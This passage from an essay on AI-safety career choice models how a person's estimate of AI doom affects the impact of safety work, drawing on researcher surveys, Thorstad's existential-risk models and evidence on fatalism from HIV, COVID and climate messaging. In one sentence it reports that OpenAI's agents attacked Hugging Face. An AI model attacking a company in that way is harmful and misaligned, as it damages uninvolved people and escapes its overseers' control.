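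Many people probably think that some possible futures are hopeless, some are safe, and the rest are open to influence. Their expected impact comes only from the open futures. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, marginal impact is k times the share of open futures times p(1−p), where p applies only within those futures.

| | Hopeless | Safe | Open | Risk if open | Total risk | Marginal impact |
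|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 90% | 10% | 0% | | 90% | 0 |
| Ines | 80% | 0% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 0.05k |
| Peter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0.09k |
| Tomas | 45% | 45% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.025k |

Ines should expect twice as much impact as Tomas, although she is far more pessimistic. But nobody at 90% with the same k as Peter can expect more than his 0.09k, because moving probability from open futures to hopeless or safe ones always lowers impact. In general, the most impact someone at p can expect is p(1−p)k. At 99% that is 0.0099k, so a person that pessimistic needs an unusually high k to have much reason to join.

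Peter does have a high k. Halving a 90% risk cuts the odds elevenfold, from 9 to 1 to 9 to 11. If that takes 10,000 years of research (an invented figure) and each year cuts the odds by the same fraction k, then k is about 0.00024. That is fifty times the k in the earlier estimate that a year's work saves 9,600 lives if the risk is 50%. Peter should expect his first year to save about 170,000 lives. He also has more reason to join if he thinks others will, because their work would bring the risk closer to 50%, where a year's work does nearly three times as much good as it does at 90%.

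Pessimists can also underrate their impact by using an estimate that leaves out other people's work. Someone who puts the risk at 99% without that work and 80% with it should use the 80%, which raises p(1−p) from 0.0099 to 0.16, about 16 times as much. If a pollster doesn't specify which estimate to give, some people who answer 99% will be in this position and have good reason to enter the field, so entry will appear to fall less at the highest estimates than it does.

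### What a huge effort could avert

Rob Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) provides some direct evidence on avertible risk. Bensinger asked respondents how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. He also asked how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them wanted.

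For the research question, he told people to compare our future with that of a world that made a "huge civilizational effort". For example, ten thousand top researchers, emulated on computers, might work together for 200 years of their own time before anyone built artificial general intelligence. The gap between our world and that one measures the risk that research could avert.

Bensinger received 44 replies, from about 38% of those he wrote to. On average, respondents put the risk from too little research at about 30% and the risk from AI that doesn't do what its deployers want at about 40%, with medians of 20% and 30%. They therefore tended to think that enough research would remove most of the danger from misaligned AI. Six of the people whose comments he published put the misalignment risk at 70% or more.

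| Too little research | Misaligned AI | What the respondent added |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | Someone might deliberately salvage a small part of the future's value |
| 80% | 70% | Much depends on whether "wanted" means people's present values or their values after reflection |
| 73% | 70% | Some dangers besides misalignment also have technical solutions |
| 60% | 80% | The research figure might rise if "technical" included philosophy and social science |
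| 50% | 70% | This assumes much better research, short of an ideal effort |
| 20% | 90% | Humanity also needs a major effort on many other things |

Only the respondent who answered 20% and 90% thought that a huge research effort would leave most of the risk in place, and even they didn't call the situation hopeless. They thought technical research was necessary but had to be part of a much broader effort. Nadia's view that nobody can change the outcome doesn't appear in the table.

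The most pessimistic respondents also blamed a larger share of the risk on too little research than moderate ones did. These six people gave average estimates of 64% for too little research and 79% for misalignment. Among the seven published commenters who put misalignment between 50% and 66%, the averages were 34% and 55%. If pessimism came mainly from thinking the problem insoluble, the most pessimistic respondents should have blamed a smaller share of the risk on too little research. But these are only thirteen people, all already in the field, and Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates left more comments.

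The moderate group's doubts were mostly about what happens after the research. One respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, thought that whoever builds powerful AI might apply a solution badly or not at all, that safe systems might always be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or that alignment might be impossible. Only the last is a reason to think all work futile, while the first two are reasons to work on policy or inside AI companies.

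The research question was also about far more than one extra career. Ten thousand people working for 200 years would do two million years of research, about 133 times the 15,000 that the student's calculator assumed the field would do in total. The respondent who answered 98% thought that the risk was at least that high and that this much research would leave no more than about 2%. If each doubling of effort divides the odds by the same factor, that factor must be about three. One more year of research, on top of the 15,000, would then save about 17,000 lives on average, compared with about 750 if each doubling cuts the odds by 5%, as the calculator assumed.

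The same respondent might instead think that researchers need a million years to solve alignment and that anything less achieves nothing. One more career would then be worthless, even though 98% of the risk could be averted. Someone with either belief could give the same answers to Bensinger's questions.

Another respondent wrote that a civilisation willing to pause everything for such a project would also accept slower and less competitive AI, and that this patience would remove most of the risk. The answers about research may therefore include some risk that only political change could avert.

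*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) gives a more realistic comparison. The survey, from August 2020, went to 135 people in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. One of the organisers later reported that the average estimate of existential catastrophe from AI was 23%, with a median of 10%. The average rose to 32% and the median to 25% on the assumption that effective altruists and people in related movements did no more work on AI safety and governance.

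Respondents therefore expected all the future work of these movements to remove about nine percentage points of risk, a modest but not negligible share of the total. Many respondents belonged to these movements, so they had reason to think well of the work, and people who thought it useless would probably not have been in the sample.

### When doubt about the work comes first

People may also be pessimistic because they doubt that the available work helps. In a more recent online argument among alignment researchers, one participant said that many LessWrong users have a high p(doom) largely because they share his intuition that "marginalist approaches don't reliably work". He used "marginalist" to describe modest improvements of the kind engineers make, as opposed to a scientific understanding of intelligence.

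If he is right, k falls as p rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people at 90% think their work cuts the odds by only a quarter as much as people at 50% think theirs does. Someone at 50% would then expect eleven times as much impact as someone at 90%, instead of three, and the entry curve would fall much more steeply.

The researcher he was arguing with agreed that the two beliefs go together, and thought logic required it. If success follows a logistic curve and humanity is near the middle, he said, there should be many ways to improve its chances. So anyone who thinks ordinary engineering is nearly useless should put the risk near one end of the scale. He allowed exceptions for people who think AI is either safe or deadly by default, with, for example, a 70% chance of the first, a 30% chance of the second, and little in between, and for people who think nobody can tell which changes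 are improvements.

His opponent was an exception, since he doubted small steps but put the risk below 50%. He could think of only one person who was unlike him in both respects, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress. Kokotajlo had told him that replacing the chief executive of one AI company could move his own p(doom) by ten percentage points or more. Someone like Kokotajlo can be very pessimistic and still think there is a great deal to do.

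The man who doubted small steps hadn't given up on the field either. He thought research into the foundations of intelligence and the workings of neural networks was robustly good, but he was unsure about most other work. His doubts affected the kind of work he favoured, as MIRI's did when it moved towards policy.

In September 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a different reason to think that much safety work changes little. AI companies pay for safety research partly because accidents damage their brands and bring lawsuits and regulation. They keep spending until another dollar on safety earns them no more than another dollar on making AI more capable. If outsiders do some of this research, the companies can do less themselves, and the total amount hardly changes.

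The writer thought that public concern works like a thermostat. Warning signs frighten people into demanding more safety, the extra safety work prevents further warning signs, and concern fades. Research that prevents small accidents might therefore only reduce the pressure for stronger action. The writer believed that public concern and companies' incentives had both risen sharply after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that they would still behave like a thermostat at the new level.

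If companies cut nine hours of safety work for every ten that an outsider adds, to use invented numbers, k would fall to a tenth of its earlier value. For people who could save 20,000 lives a year in another career, the earlier range of 3% to 97% would shrink to just 50%, and those with any other estimate would do more good in the other career.

This kind of futility doesn't depend on pessimism, because someone who puts the risk at 10% loses nine-tenths of their impact, as does someone who puts it at 90%. The writer also didn't think it applied to ambitious alignment research, political advocacy or methods for verifying a treaty. People who accept the argument have a reason to switch to that work, and a reason to leave the field only if they can't switch.

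### Is there less to save if the risk is high?

Impact also depends on what survival is worth. Multiplying the reduction in risk by eight billion lives, as earlier calculations did, assumes that survival is worth the same to everyone. It may be worth less to people who expect humanity to face the same danger again.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and in every century there is the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

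v(1−r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone's work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and doesn't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1−r)/r for the future, or v/r in total. The work is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on r. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more of it, but the expected future is shorter by the same proportion, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk.

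If the work lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, δ, it is worth δ × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk. Cutting a 20% risk by one point is worth a twentieth of a century, while cutting a 2% risk by one point is worth half a century. So pessimists should value the same reduction less. Thorstad concludes that pessimism weakens the case for treating extinction as overwhelmingly more important than problems such as poverty, though he still thinks reducing the risk may be worthwhile.

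If each year's work removes k × r(1−r) of risk, as in the odds model, it is worth

k × r(1−r) × v/r = k × v × (1−r).

The reason to enter falls steadily as the estimate of doom, r, rises. Someone at 50% has about half as much reason as someone at 1%, and someone at 99% has about a hundredth as much. If people in the earlier invented population of 1,000 entered in proportion to 1−r, the field's average estimate would be 10.4%, compared with 18.0% for the whole population.

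In practice, AI safety researchers seem more worried than other AI experts, which suggests that few of them chose their careers by this calculation. Thorstad argues that growing pessimism makes us "significantly less enthusiastic" about reducing existential risk, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). His models show that pessimists *should* value the work less under certain assumptions, but they don't show whether pessimists actually do.

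For AI, the most doubtful of these assumptions is that the risk stays the same in every century. Many people expect one dangerous period, while companies learn to build superintelligence, and a much safer world afterwards. Thorstad examines this idea, which he calls the time of perils. He asks readers to imagine a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, followed by a long and happy life. It would make sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If the 20% daily risk lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time they had left.

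He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the high risk lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth 0.4 centuries, and if it lasts 50, the cut is worth 0.1, the same as if the risk never fell.

The value of work again follows an inverted U if the danger lasts only this century. If the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century, surviving this century is worth 10,000 expected centuries however high the present risk, so the value of work is again proportional to r(1−r). The next table shows how the value of a person's work changes as their risk estimate rises.

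| | Only people alive now count | Future centuries count, constant risk | Future centuries count, danger ends this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work removes a share of the risk | Rises | Stays the same | Rises |
| Work removes a share of the odds | Rises to 50%, then falls | Falls | Rises to 50%, then falls |

In Thorstad's formula, the value of surviving a longer danger is proportional to the chance of surviving it. If work cuts this century's odds of catastrophe by a fixed share, its value peaks when the risk per century is 33% for a danger lasting two centuries and 17% for one lasting five. The total risks over those periods are 56% and 60%. People who give a p(doom) usually mean the total risk, so the value of work still peaks at a p(doom) near the middle of the scale.

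Thorstad doubts that such a safe period is coming, but he discusses AI only in a footnote. There he acknowledges the argument that advanced AI could end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage such risks, but says it raises too many questions for one paper. One reader of Riley Harris's forum summary thought this left out the main reason people expect the danger to be brief. Another replied that a paper should be about one thing and that the idea of a godlike AI fixing everything forever was severely unproven, but later agreed that the argument deserved more than a footnote.

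The difference matters even to someone who isn't sure that the danger will be brief. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, complained that academic critics like him don't take enough account of uncertainty about which model is right. If someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and 200 in the second. The average is about 20, almost all of it from the less likely case. Someone who cares about the distant future and thinks a safe period is possible therefore has little reason to follow the falling curve, although the p(1−p) ceiling still applies to them.

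### What a career costs when time is short

People deciding whether to enter also consider what they would give up. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, predicted in an essay about the resignation that many more would leave. He expected people who joined AI companies to make AI safer to ask what they are doing there if their p(doom) doesn't fall despite their efforts. He expected those who joined to build superintelligence to ask why they should work hundred-hour weeks in the last six months before it arrives, since it will arrive without them. He thought both groups would go home to their families, friends and books.

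He quoted C. S. Lewis, who wrote that the atomic bomb should find people "doing sensible and human things". Lewis's list includes working and teaching as well as playing tennis and bathing the children, so it isn't a clear argument for leaving a job. In Alberto's account, Coxon left because he didn't want to help cause a catastrophe. Someone could leave an AI company for that reason and then do safety work elsewhere, so Coxon isn't a clear example of futility either.

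The case for going home, which Turner rejected, is stronger for people who expect to have little time left, because an evening with their children is a larger share of four years than of forty.

But expecting an early death also makes some sacrifices cheaper. The economists Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, described a "dead-anyway" effect. Suppose someone has a chance p of dying and can pay c dollars to lower it by a small amount, ε. Let u be the value to them of being alive, and m the value of one more dollar while they live. Paying gives them an expected gain of ε × u. They lose the use of the money only if they survive, because otherwise they couldn't have spent it, so the expected loss is c × m × (1−p). The most they should pay is

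c = ε × u ÷ [m × (1−p)].

Someone with a 90% chance of dying should pay ten times as much for the same reduction in risk as someone whose risk is close to zero, if money is worthless to them after death. The effect is weaker for most people because they leave money to heirs they care about. Human extinction would kill the heirs too, so the effect should be strongest there.

Many of the drawbacks of an AI safety career come later, such as lower savings, a smaller pension or a missed qualification. A pessimist has, by their own estimate, only a 1−p chance of living to face them. If all the drawbacks were of this kind, 1−p would multiply both the expected impact, k × p(1−p), and the expected drawbacks. It would then cancel, leaving k × p, so the reason to enter would keep rising with worry even when p is high enough that impact falls.

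People who take up safety work give up time with family now, whether or not catastrophe comes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety career is worth 100 × p(1−p) to someone, and that what they give up for it would be worth 5 to them if they were sure to survive.

| When the costs come | Risk estimates at which people enter |
|---|---|
| All now | 5% to 95% |
| Half now, half after the danger | 5% to 97% |
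| All after the danger | 5% and above |

Pessimists should therefore enter more readily if the main sacrifice is a pension than if it is evenings and weekends. Entry would still fall at the highest estimates of doom if people had to give up anything now, but perhaps only among those who are almost certain of it.

It isn't clear how well the dead-anyway effect describes what people do. *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Breyer and Felder, 2005) re-examined the theory, and a working paper on the same question, *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), notes that the usual explanation assumes there are no markets for annuities or life insurance. Someone who buys an annuity gives up money they might not live to spend in return for a higher income while alive, so a likely death no longer makes money worth less to them. This objection matters less for AI catastrophe, since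 ordinary insurers don't base their prices on the beliefs of someone who expects everyone to die in 2030.

Evidence from health is less favourable. *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction* (Gerking, Adamowicz and colleagues, 2017) found that parents would pay less for a given reduction in the risk of heart disease if their initial risk was higher. Where the initial risk was 40% below average, they would pay at least 70% more. Other economists have found support for the theory in some surveys and none in others. Heart disease is often survivable and its risks are far from 99%, so the result doesn't show what someone nearly certain of doom would sacrifice, but it counts against assuming that people value a reduction more when the risk is greater.

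A short horizon also leaves less time to become useful. If a career in AI safety lasts only the 3.6 years that the student's calculator assumes, someone who needs a year of training would spend more than a quarter of that time training, and someone who needs three years would spend five-sixths. An experienced machine-learning researcher might need a few months. If people who are close to certain of doom also expect it soon, students and people changing careers have the weakest reason to enter, even if they think the work would help.

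## Whether people give up when a danger seems overwhelming: evidence from health and climate

Health workers and climate campaigners have argued for decades about whether frightening people makes them act or give up, and researchers have tested the question in experiments. A message can change how likely people think a disaster is, or how much they think they can do about it. The inverted U depends on both beliefs. On that view, people who put the chance of doom at 99% stay out of AI safety because they no longer expect their work to help, even though the danger frightens them as much as ever.

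### HIV risk in Malawi

People usually take fewer risks with something they believe to be more dangerous. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, explains why this can reverse for an incurable disease such as HIV. Someone who thinks a single unprotected encounter is almost certain to infect them, and who has already had several, will conclude they probably have the virus. Being careful can't undo that, so they have little reason to be careful. Someone who expects exposures they can't prevent, for example because condoms break, also has little reason to be careful.

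The chance of catching the virus from n exposures, each with a risk of x, is 1 − (1−x)ⁿ. Suppose someone can't avoid four exposures and is deciding whether to risk a fifth.

| Risk per exposure | Chance of infection from the first four | Added by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 34.4% | 6.6 points |
| 20% | 59.0% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 93.8% | 3.1 points |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.01 points |

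Avoiding a fifth exposure matters most when each exposure carries a 20% risk. Above that, the more infectious someone thinks the virus is, the less they gain from caution. Kerwin's version of the formula puts the turning point at a 63% risk per act for one act and 22% for four. Both figures give a 63% total chance of infection. Marginal impact peaked at the same level in the model that treats AI catastrophe as a monthly hazard, because the two calculations are the same. Someone who thinks a dozen companies will each take a huge gamble with superintelligence is like someone who can't avoid a dozen exposures, since stopping one gamble would hardly change the outcome.

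Kerwin tested this in 2012 in Zomba district, in southern Malawi. Interviewers surveyed 1,503 sexually active adults in 70 randomly chosen villages, and surveyed 1,292 of them again one to four months later. In the half of the villages assigned to receive information, they ended the first interview by explaining that about 10% of people who have regular unprotected sex with an infected partner for a year catch the virus. That is about one in a thousand per act.

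People had believed the risk was far higher. In the villages that did not receive the information, the average estimate of the risk of infection was 74% for a single sex act with an infected partner and 91% for a year. The information lowered both figures by nearly 40 percentage points. If caution rises with perceived risk, this should have made people less careful. On Kerwin's account, though, it should have made the most pessimistic people more careful, because it gave them reason to think they could still avoid infection.

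The results fit both predictions. On average, people who received the information had 11% more sex in the week before the second interview than people who didn't. The information reduced sexual activity by 49% among the tenth of people with the highest initial estimates, and increased it slightly or not at all among the other nine tenths. The fall was also much larger among people who had been more sexually active before the experiment, as we would expect if more past exposures gave them more reason to despair.

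That top tenth contained only 112 people, and Kerwin couldn't assign beliefs at random. Its members were older than the rest and had been sexually active for longer, although the effect remained after adjusting for such differences. Nearly half of the gap also came from people in the top tenth who received no information. Their average rose from 1.9 to 2.6 sex acts a week, while the average in the information villages fell from 1.7 to 0.9. Kerwin thinks the rise is consistent with fatalism, but in a group this small some of it could be chance. The trial's public registration, *Testing for Fatalism* (2020), came eight years after the fieldwork, though his 2012 working paper had already used the same main measures.

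People gave up at a higher perceived risk than the formula implies. Kerwin puts the turning point in his data at a perceived risk above 80% for each act with a randomly chosen partner. Four exposures at 80% would bring the chance of infection to 99.8%. He suggests that people may imagine a cut-off below which they are safe and above which infection is certain. If potential entrants to AI safety thought this way, entry would rise or stay level over most of the range of perceived risk and drop only near the top.

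The information also affected whether people sought help. Among the most pessimistic tenth, it raised the share who said they had taken an HIV test since the first interview by about 25 percentage points. Getting tested is a step towards dealing with a danger, like applying for an AI safety training course. However, people may have overreported testing, since other research in the district found self-reported rates over four times the official ones.

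Kerwin changed only how risky people thought sex was. For the most pessimistic, though, believing the risk was lower also meant believing that caution might work, which is the link the inverted U relies on. Months of careful behaviour also resemble a career more than a single donation does. The main difference from AI safety work is who benefits. A careful person can often protect themselves whatever their neighbours do, whereas one safety researcher can't survive a catastrophe that everyone else fails to prevent. People who give up on protecting themselves might give up even sooner on a danger they share with eight billion others, or they might feel a duty to other people and keep going.

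### Longer lives and infectious viruses

Two other studies in Malawi looked at efforts to make people less pessimistic about how long they would live. In *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020) gave adults aged 45 and over accurate information about the risk of death. A year later, they took fewer sexual risks and invested more in their farms. *Mortality risk information and health-seeking behavior during an epidemic* (2024) followed up a 2017 programme with the same aim and found that it had improved health behaviour, including take-up of COVID-19 vaccines.

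In both cases, less pessimistic people made more effort, but neither case proves that people had thought caution was futile. Ciancio and colleagues suggest another explanation for the change in sexual behaviour. People who learned that those with HIV live longer may have concluded that more of their potential partners were infected, and become more careful because the danger seemed greater. The farm result is easier to apply to careers. Seed and fertiliser cost money now and pay off later, as a year of training does, so people who expect to live longer have more reason to buy them. This supports the idea that someone who expects doom soon will be reluctant to retrain, whatever they think of the work.

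Good news about AIDS has also made people less careful. *Learning from Others' HIV Testing* reports an experiment in rural Malawi that gave randomly chosen people incentives to learn their HIV results. As more people in a community learned theirs, others lowered their estimates of how many deaths AIDS caused, and condom use fell. People ordinarily take less care when a danger seems smaller, and participants in Kerwin's experiment did the same on average.

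The evidence from COVID-19 is also mixed. *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw a high expert estimate of how infectious the virus was, others saw a low one, and a third group saw neither. People who came to think the virus more infectious were less willing to keep their distance from others, though the finding is about what they said they would do rather than what they did. Kerwin sees this as similar to his own result, but he notes that the effect didn't vary with people's beliefs in the way his model implies.

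Bundorf, DeMatteis and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Perceptions and Private Protective Behaviors*, found that people's beliefs about the risk of economic activities predicted how they changed those activities, independently of government measures. On average, people greatly overestimated the risk, but this didn't make them ignore it. Because this was a survey, it can't show that the beliefs caused the behaviour. People who already stayed at home may have found it comforting to think that going out was dangerous.

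Psychologists have also measured fatalism directly. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* defines it as the belief that one's actions have little or no significant impact on important outcomes. This definition doesn't mention probability, so someone who thinks AI will be safe or deadly whatever anyone does is equally fatalistic whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* describes an American experiment by Hayes and Clerk, in which people with more fatalistic beliefs were less inclined to support measures against the virus after they had seen a message about it. The experiment doesn't show whether a high estimate of danger makes people fatalistic.

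### Messages meant to frighten

Health campaigns often use fear appeals, which warn people of the harm they will suffer if they don't follow some advice. In the 1950s, the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and others proposed that these messages work best at moderate strength. If a film about lung disease is too mild, smokers will ignore it. If it is too horrifying, they will avoid it, stop listening or decide that the film-makers are exaggerating. This is another inverted U, but unlike in AI safety, fear itself drives people away, whether or not the advice would help them.

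Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) looked for this downturn in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61% of those who didn't.

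Comparing levels of fear across separate studies is unreliable, because one research team's "moderate" may be another's "low". To test whether high fear works less well than moderate fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore used only studies that included several levels. They found no support for that prediction and only partial support for the opposite one, that high fear works better, so the results don't rule out an effect that levels off. They concluded that no one had identified any circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

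That is fairly strong evidence that fear by itself does not paralyse people, at least at the levels experimenters can use. But *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages* points out that ethical limits may have kept past experiments to low to moderate fear. No ethics committee would let researchers convince volunteers that they and their children have a 99% chance of dying. The paper also reports an inverted U of its own, in which stronger fear appeals raised negative emotions up to a threshold and then lowered them, although it measured emotions and not what people did. Only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis came with a direct measure of how frightened people were.

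### Feeling able to act

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories about excessive drinking, summarises Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model, which describes two responses to a threatening message. People can control the danger by doing what the message recommends, or control their fear by resisting the message. In the model, the choice depends on whether they feel able to follow the advice (self-efficacy) and whether they think the advice works (response efficacy).

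In AI safety, self-efficacy would be the belief that you could learn to do useful research, and response efficacy the belief that such research lowers the risk. A biologist who thinks alignment can be solved, but not by her, has little self-efficacy, while a gifted programmer who thinks it cannot be solved has little response efficacy. Both might stay out of the field, and a survey of only their p(doom) would not show why.

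Tannenbaum and colleagues found evidence that fear appeals work less well without a statement that people can do something useful. They also tested whether fear appeals without such a statement do harm, and the evidence didn't support that.

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok used stricter criteria, counting only the six experiments that varied both the threat and people's sense of efficacy, in every combination, and measured behaviour. Raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and raising efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (by 0.71). Both meta-analyses found that fear works better when people feel able to act, but they disagree about whether it has any effect otherwise. The larger one includes attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. The smaller one rests on so few experiments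 that one or two new ones could alter its results.

The wider dispute over whether fear appeals work is still unsettled. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces it back at least to a 1969 review by Higbee, and notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

If threat works only when people feel able to act, the effect of a higher risk estimate depends on what happens to their sense of efficacy. In these experiments, researchers vary threat and efficacy separately. A frightening leaflet about smoking and a mild one can give the same advice, and quitting is just as useful to readers of either. But people who become nearly certain of AI catastrophe have often lost faith in safety research too, so their sense of efficacy falls as the threat rises. An experiment that holds efficacy constant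 can't show the downturn that the inverted U predicts, because it removes the fall in efficacy that would cause it.

If the difference between 0.31 and 0.71 applied to AI safety, a recruiter talking to someone who already thinks the danger is great would do better to show them a useful job than to frighten them further.

Most of the advice in these studies is also much easier to follow than "change your career". Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than something they must keep doing, such as exercising. A career is also something people must keep doing, and it is a much larger commitment. Even for vaccination, there is little evidence on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes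 and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in uptake between tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal.

### Hope and doubt about climate change

Climate change is a closer match for AI than tetanus is, because no one can escape it by their own efforts. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a 2019 study by Jennifer Marlon and colleagues of people who believed that climate change was happening. The researchers distinguished "constructive doubt" from "fatalistic doubt". People with constructive doubt doubted that others would do enough, and agreed with statements such as "most people are unwilling to take individual action". Fatalistic doubt meant agreeing that humans can't affect climate change because "you can't fight Mother Nature".

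They divided hope in a similar way. Constructive hope was the belief that humanity will rise to the occasion, and false hope the belief that nature will take care of the problem. They asked people how likely they were to do things such as contact officials or sign petitions. People with more constructive hope or constructive doubt were more politically engaged and more supportive of climate policy. People with more false hope or fatalistic doubt were less engaged and less supportive.

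Two people who are equally gloomy about the climate could therefore behave quite differently, and the same could be true of AI. Someone who puts the risk at 90% because companies are too reckless and governments too slow has something like constructive doubt. MIRI's leaders, who want governments to step in, mostly talk this way. Someone who gives the same estimate because they think nothing could control a superintelligence or stop people from building one has something like fatalistic doubt. On this evidence, people's reasons for thinking the risk is high may affect whether they enter the field more than how high they think it is.

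Marlon and colleagues measured beliefs without changing them, so the causation could run the other way. For example, people who campaign may become hopeful because they meet other campaigners. People who agree that you can't fight Mother Nature may mean that climate change isn't our fault, in which case they may be less worried as well as more fatalistic. The study also measured intentions to do things that take minutes, and saying you would sign a petition is a much smaller commitment than leaving your job.

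A much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), did try to change people's minds, comparing eleven climate messages and other interventions suggested by experts. According to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, the project involved 258 researchers and 59,508 eligible participants in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. One intervention, a gloomy message meant to arouse negative emotions, made people more willing to share information about climate change. But neither it nor any of the other ten increased the more effortful action that the study measured.

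The gloomy message stirred emotion without giving people anything new to do. There was only one strength of message, so the comparison can show whether gloom works better than no message, but not whether extreme gloom is worse than moderate gloom. For careers, the difference between sharing and effort matters more. If gloom can get people to share a post, which takes seconds, but not to do a few minutes of tedious work, its effect on sharing tells us almost nothing about who will retrain for a year. This difference may help explain why a frightening book about AI can attract many readers but few recruits.

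*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports another comparison of messages, in which giving people feedback on their carbon footprints failed to change their behaviour. People who learn their footprint find out how much harm they do, but not whether stopping would make any difference to the climate.

### Messages about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether messages about AI catastrophe make people less willing to act once the danger looks nearly certain. The closest is the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, in which the audience became more worried during the event. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, and the share who felt very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%.

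People who were more worried also supported action more, but agreeing with a statement takes little effort. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they note that people who had just heard a talk about extinction may have felt some pressure to give higher estimates. They also didn't ask whether anyone intended to act. Even if they had, the answers would not have distinguished between the views of how risk estimates affect entry into the field, because the average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, near the middle of the scale. That rise would increase willingness to act by 13% if willingness were proportional to the estimate p, but would reduce it by 2% if it were proportional to p(1−p). Only 89 people completed both surveys, too few to tell these two possibilities apart.

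A better experiment would use estimates further apart. Suppose researchers could persuade one randomly chosen group that the risk was 50% and another that it was 95%, and then offered everyone a place on a demanding training course. If entry is proportional to worry, the second group should apply nearly twice as often as the first. If entry levels off, the two groups should apply equally often. If it follows p(1−p), the second group should apply only about a fifth as often. Differences this large would show up in a study of a few thousand people if enough of them applied.

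The hard part would be changing their beliefs. An hour with Soares moved the Harvard audience's beliefs by six points. Kerwin moved villagers' beliefs by nearly 40, because they were wrong about a risk that doctors had measured and he could tell them the true figure. Nobody has measured the risk from AI, so researchers have no true figure to give, and inventing one would be dishonest.

Kerwin's approach suggests a way round this by starting with people who are already close to certain. Researchers could recruit potential entrants who put the risk above 90%, show a random half of them real examples of safety work that had changed what AI companies or governments did, and compare how many in each half applied for the course. If futility keeps pessimists out, more of the people who saw the examples should apply, even if their estimates of doom hardly moved.

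## Whether the AI safety field's own numbers show a fall in entry at the top

If near-certainty of doom keeps people out of AI safety, the share of people who are nearly certain should be smaller in the field than in the population it draws on. Checking this requires figures for both groups.

### What the field's leaders answered in 2026

The Summit on Existential Security brings together invited leaders in AI safety and related work. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, its organisers asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

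The average was 34.1%, the median 25% and the standard deviation 24.2 points. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but a second cluster answered 50% or more, including nine people (15%) who answered 70% or more.

No respondent was as pessimistic as Yampolskiy, at 99%, so people who are nearly certain of doom may be avoiding the field. But the question covered more than AI, and one respondent's estimate came mostly from the effects of technology on civilisation, such as a nuclear war after a collapse. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One didn't count a future without today's humans if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely.

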